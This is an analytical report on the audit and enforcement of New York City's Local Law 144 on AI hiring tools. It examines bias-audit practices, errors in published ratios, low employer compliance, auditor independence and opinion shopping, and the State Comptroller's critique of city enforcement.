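All six audits in the second table used indirect verification, meaning that the company that made the tool also ran the bias tests. BABL AI's *NYC Bias Audit* advertises this method as convenient, telling clients that they need no software integration and can "just submit" their documentation. Brown asked the city in 2022 whether verification would satisfy the law, but the city never answered.

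Lam and colleagues argue that this approach is efficient when a company has many algorithms and its own audit team. They add that it separates the people who run the tests from the people who judge them, and that auditors who had run the tests themselves might lack the "critical distance" to assess their own work. They concede that direct testing may better prevent rubber-stamping.

The efficiency argument is plausible, but the distance argument is weaker because the company has a stronger interest in a good result than an outside tester would. Eightfold's 2023 audit came closer to solving both problems, since TruEra ran the tests and BABL AI checked them. By 2025, Eightfold was running its own tests.

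Verification can fail if the company being audited is dishonest. BABL AI admits in *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the British government's website, that companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without its auditors noticing. The auditors interview employees, observe some of the analysis and inspect samples of the data, which should make deception harder.

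Some honest mistakes reached the published reports. The 2023 report on pymetrics lists 197,821 men in its table for sex but 237,416 men in its table for combined groups. The first number cannot be smaller, because every man in the combined groups should also be counted in the table for sex. The figures would be consistent if someone had swapped the labels for men and women in the first table, which would mean that women, not men, had the higher selection rate.

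The same report appears to contain a counting error. Its table for race has 161,030 white applicants, of whom the tool selected 55.4%, or about 89,200. The table for combined groups has 152,744 white men and women, of whom the tool also selected about 89,200. This would mean the tool selected almost none of the 8,286 white applicants of unknown sex. The pattern is the same for every other race. More likely, pymetrics included applicants of unknown sex in the totals but left them out of the numbers selected. Correcting this would change the main ratios by only about 0.02.

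Eightfold's 2025 report lists an impact ratio of 0.932 for men, but dividing the rates beside it (0.599 by 0.624) gives 0.960. It also lists 50.9 million applications missing sex, race or both, but 53.2 million missing sex, which is impossible because the first group includes the second. None of these mistakes moves a ratio across 0.8, and some may be typing errors made after the auditors had checked the results, but a reader can find them using only the report and a calculator. BABL AI passed Eightfold on its 2025 criterion requiring evidence that the calculations are accurate.

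BABL AI's criteria can be read generously. Until at least late 2024, one required the data to be "within one year" of the start of testing. Gem passed with data going back to December 2018, nearly six years before its tests. BABL AI may have required only the latest records to be recent. The criterion does not appear in its 2025 reports.

### Independence and the meaning of a pass

BABL AI says in its reports that it meets the definitions of independence used by ForHumanity and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that its fees do not depend on the result. Its lead auditors hold ForHumanity certificates. In BABL AI's *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, Brown says the firm also trains and certifies auditors through its own programme. These commitments go beyond the city's rules, but ForHumanity is not very independent of the firm, whose chief executive is one of its fellows. A public board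 oversees financial auditors, and Lam and colleagues acknowledge that AI audits may be of lower quality while comparable oversight is undeveloped.

The firm's work before an audit is harder to assess. According to BABL AI, it asks prospective clients whether they have tested their tools sufficiently and gives "guidance" to those that need more preparation. Designing a company's bias test would compromise the auditor's independence, though telling the company which documents are missing would not. The case study does not specify how the firm limits its guidance.

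This preparation may help explain why failures are hard to find. BABL AI's audits can end in a pass, minor remediations or a fail, but every tool in the two tables passed. Companies with inadequate tests may never reach an audit. A vendor whose tool did fail could improve it or find another auditor before offering it to employers in New York.

A pass means that, in the auditor's opinion, the company's tests and documents satisfied BABL AI's criteria. The auditor aims for "reasonable assurance" that the company's statements contain no important errors, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. The criteria do not require any particular impact ratio. BABL AI states in its reports that it has not certified the tool as "bias-free" or decided whether it is an AEDT under the law.

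Vendors have described audit results less carefully. Pymetrics told employers in a note that the audit's findings ensured that its tools were "fair and unbiased". HiringBranch, which assesses soft skills, volunteered for an audit and passed all three parts. Its research chief said in HR Tech Feed's *HiringBranch to Audit its Algorithms* that the audit confirmed that the company could hire people "without introducing bias into the process". Eightfold AI reproduced BABL AI's caveat about bias, but also claimed that women outscored men in every racial and ethnic group. Its own table contradicts that claim, with Asian women at 62.1% and Asian men at 64.1%.

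## What happened after July 2023: compliance, enforcement and incentives for auditors

New York City has no central register of bias audits, so outsiders have to measure compliance by searching employers' websites one by one. A team from Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society did this about four months after enforcement began and published the results in *Null Compliance* (2024).

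The team trained 155 Cornell students to look for audits and candidate notices as a job applicant might. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on an employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The team chose the 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
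| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 5% of the employers had posted an audit, and only 11 had posted both an audit and a notice that met the team's reading of the law. These figures may be too low. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent directly to applicants. They also had trouble finding audits and notices, and often ran out of time after clicking through nearly twenty pages. But the team's list included employers it already knew had published audits, which would have raised the rate.

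A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use an AEDT, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it is withholding or has posted somewhere obscure. A notice that appears to be missing may have been sent by e-mail. Some of these employers are breaking the law, but outsiders cannot tell which ones. The team called this situation "null compliance" and reported a rate of confirmed compliance but no rate of non-compliance.

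More audits have appeared since then. The Cornell team had found 19 public reports a month after enforcement began, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of 44 by November 2024. But a count of published audits can't show how many there should be. The central register that the Cornell team recommended would make audits easier to find, but it would not show which employers should have filed one.

### Exempt employers and employers that ignore the law

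Brown had warned the city that hardly any tool would meet its three conditions for "substantially assist". If he was right, most employers without an audit may be acting legally. If instead their tools are covered and they are ignoring the law, widening the definition would not help much without better enforcement.

The Cornell team sent a survey to 387 employers through Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and 26 completed it. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. That fits Brown's warning, but an employer that used no such software would have given the same answer, and one with no jobs in the city might have too.

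Employers' public statements are better evidence. Some told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but sole reliance is only one of the three conditions. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not an AEDT. In the survey, another company said it used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, which is a legal way to avoid an audit.

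Auditors had also seen employers exempt themselves. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Several complained that the law's definition of covered tools was too open to interpretation, and one said it created "huge loopholes". Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The researchers concluded that most companies considered their tools exempt.

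Sixteen interviews are too few to establish what most companies think. Auditors also lose business when a client decides it is exempt, and some of the researchers had commented on the city's draft rules. But the interviewees had dealt with these clients directly, and their account matches what employers posted.

Some employers also appear to have disregarded the law. In *'Everyone Ignores' New York City's Workplace AI Law*, Ottaway (2024) reported for Law360 that experts on the employers' side considered it a toothless flop. Several audit firms told researchers that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post the audits. If those clients kept using the tools in New York, they broke the law, and its narrow definition did not exempt them.

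So some employers used the definition to stay outside the law, as Brown expected, and others appear to have ignored rules they knew applied. Nobody has measured the size of either group. Brown's stronger claim, that tools meet the definition's conditions only extremely rarely, is also untested. Testing it would require finding out how recruiters at many companies weigh the tools' scores.

### Why an employer might withhold an audit

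An employer that has paid for an audit may still have reason to hide it. The law sets no pass mark, but a ratio below 0.8 can help someone sue the employer for discrimination under other laws. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is safer than publishing such evidence. Even a ratio above 0.8 is not a complete defence, so an employer with a fairly good result could also prefer not to publish it.

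The fines do little to change this calculation. The researchers put the maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate and excluding failures to notify candidates. An employer that estimated a 1% chance of paying that amount would expect to lose $5,475 a year by withholding its audit, while defending a single discrimination case could cost much more.

The published results suggest that employers post only favorable audits. The team found 13 different reports among the 18 employers, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and her colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but took it down before the students began searching. It did not reply to the team's questions, and it may just have stopped using the tool.

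Besides withholding, another possible explanation is that vendors with better tools may be more willing to seek an audit. The city's formula for scores may also contribute, because it does not use the employer's actual cutoff. A tool that an auditor has seen fail at that cutoff could still pass under the formula.

Since these studies appeared, the federal government's retreat from disparate impact has presumably made employers less afraid to publish audit results, but private claimants and the city's human rights commission remain a risk.

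### Data, roles and opinion shopping

Even employers that wanted an audit could struggle to get one. The law puts duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that non-disclosure agreements blocked their access, and one described having to be "kind of aggressive" with vendors. The same auditor compared clients' reactions to poor results to the stages of grief, with clients first suggesting that the auditor must have the wrong data. Other clients did not record sex or ethnicity and believed this made bias impossible.

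Some firms filled these gaps badly. Auditors said colleagues in the industry still inferred race from names, although the city prohibits it. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the country's population is. If the client also assumed that half the applicants it selected were women, the impact ratio would be 1.00 whether or not the tool favored one sex.

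Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing which records to test. One interviewee said the city's guidance barely mentioned sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". The interviewee's firm did not do this, but a reader of the published summary could not easily tell if an auditor had.

The interviewees did not agree on what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some performed the audit, some advised on how to fix the problems it found, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Several offered more than one of these services. Two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts such combinations in financial auditing. Another said that working closely with a client had improved the client's data and therefore the audit. Both points are reasonable, but a firm that sells advice has a financial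 interest in making the second. Some employers had assigned early audits to another of their own departments, which the final rule does not allow.

Lam and colleagues, including Brown, argue that this market rewards weak auditing. Almost nothing stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win clients, and clients can look for the auditor most likely to give a favourable opinion, which financial regulators call opinion shopping. This makes strict independence a business risk. If one firm refuses to audit any vendor it has advised, while a competitor sells advice and an audit together, a vendor that wants both will go to the competitor. The city will accept the competitor's audit as long as it meets the minimum rules.

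All six authors worked for BABL AI, which claims to follow stricter independence standards than the city requires, so they were partly describing their own firm's competitive problem. The argument is still sound, but it also applies to BABL AI, which has to attract clients who would rather pass their audits.

Their next criticism is that the law requires neither a pass nor any action on the bias an audit uncovers. This complicates their first criticism, because an employer has less reason than a public company to shop for a favourable opinion when an unfavourable audit meets the city's requirement just as well. The employer may instead want a low fee, a quick report, or ratios that will not attract a lawsuit. Vendors have a stronger motive to seek a favourable opinion, because they can use a pass in their marketing.

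If the city required tools to pass their audits but didn't supervise auditors, opinion shopping would probably get worse. Employers would need a good result to keep using their tools, and auditors could still compete on leniency. Lam and colleagues want public bodies to certify standards and oversee auditors as well as enforce the law. This would cost the city more than its present approach.

They also criticise the law for relying on employers to disclose their own results. The Cornell team's findings support this criticism more directly than the one about opinion shopping. Auditors described clients that hid results, but there is little direct evidence that clients chose auditors for being lenient.

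### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies in the state, examined how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In an audit published on 2 December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper noted in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about AEDTs in those two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). One reason for the low number may be that complaints did not reach the department. When the state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, 75% never got through to DCWP. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP's website also lacked clear instructions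 for complaints about hiring tools.

A working hotline would not have been enough, because candidates who receive no notice may never learn that software scored them. Employers that ignore the law entirely are therefore the least likely to attract complaints.

DCWP also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells audits under the law. One company may have several of the violations, so the figure does not mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law.

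The department had an enforcement workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office on possible violations. Lam and colleagues had worried about this kind of problem with auditors' independence, but the problems don't show that any employer had looked for an auditor who would give a favorable opinion.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review could not have caught an employer that had published nothing. DCWP told the state auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although it had hardly looked where such evidence would be.

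*Null Compliance* had stated that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the state auditors found that the department could act without a complaint and rarely did. DCWP blamed a lack of resources. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had already told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that it had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described its method as "an education-first approach".

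DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, staff training, more help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers renewed their audits each year. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which might show how much weight recruiters give to a score.

But the department would not study why it received so few complaints, or set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations that the state auditors had found, though it said it might review some of them. The changes it accepted should improve how it handles the cases that reach it, but its refusals left employers with no published audit at about the same risk of enforcement as before.

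### Enforcement under Sam Levine

DCWP has changed considerably since then. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their AEDTs.

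Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, as reported in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. This is quite different from Mayuga's education-first approach, and it removes part of the department's excuse about resources. Levine also spoke at the City Council's October 2026 hearing on AI.

The largest result so far came in September 2026, when the city recovered a record $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, in a case unrelated to hiring tools (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*, 2026). The new division helped with the case. In Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*, the division's leader, Sam Krinsky, discussed plans to use analytics in wage and hour enforcement.

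An analyst could use those skills under Local Law 144 to check published ratios for arithmetic errors, or to compare employers' job postings with vendors' customer lists and find companies that use a tool but have posted no audit. A bias audit case would be less attractive than a pay case, though, because it would normally end in a modest fine paid to the city, while a pay case can return money to thousands of workers.

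The city does not appear to have announced a fine or settlement under Local Law 144 by early December 2026. A bill from Council member Julie Won, which was in committee in May, would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP with its own complaint portal. The office could recommend enforcement action and new rules but could not impose penalties. DCWP does not need the bill to pass to take up the potential violations it declined to investigate fully in 2025.
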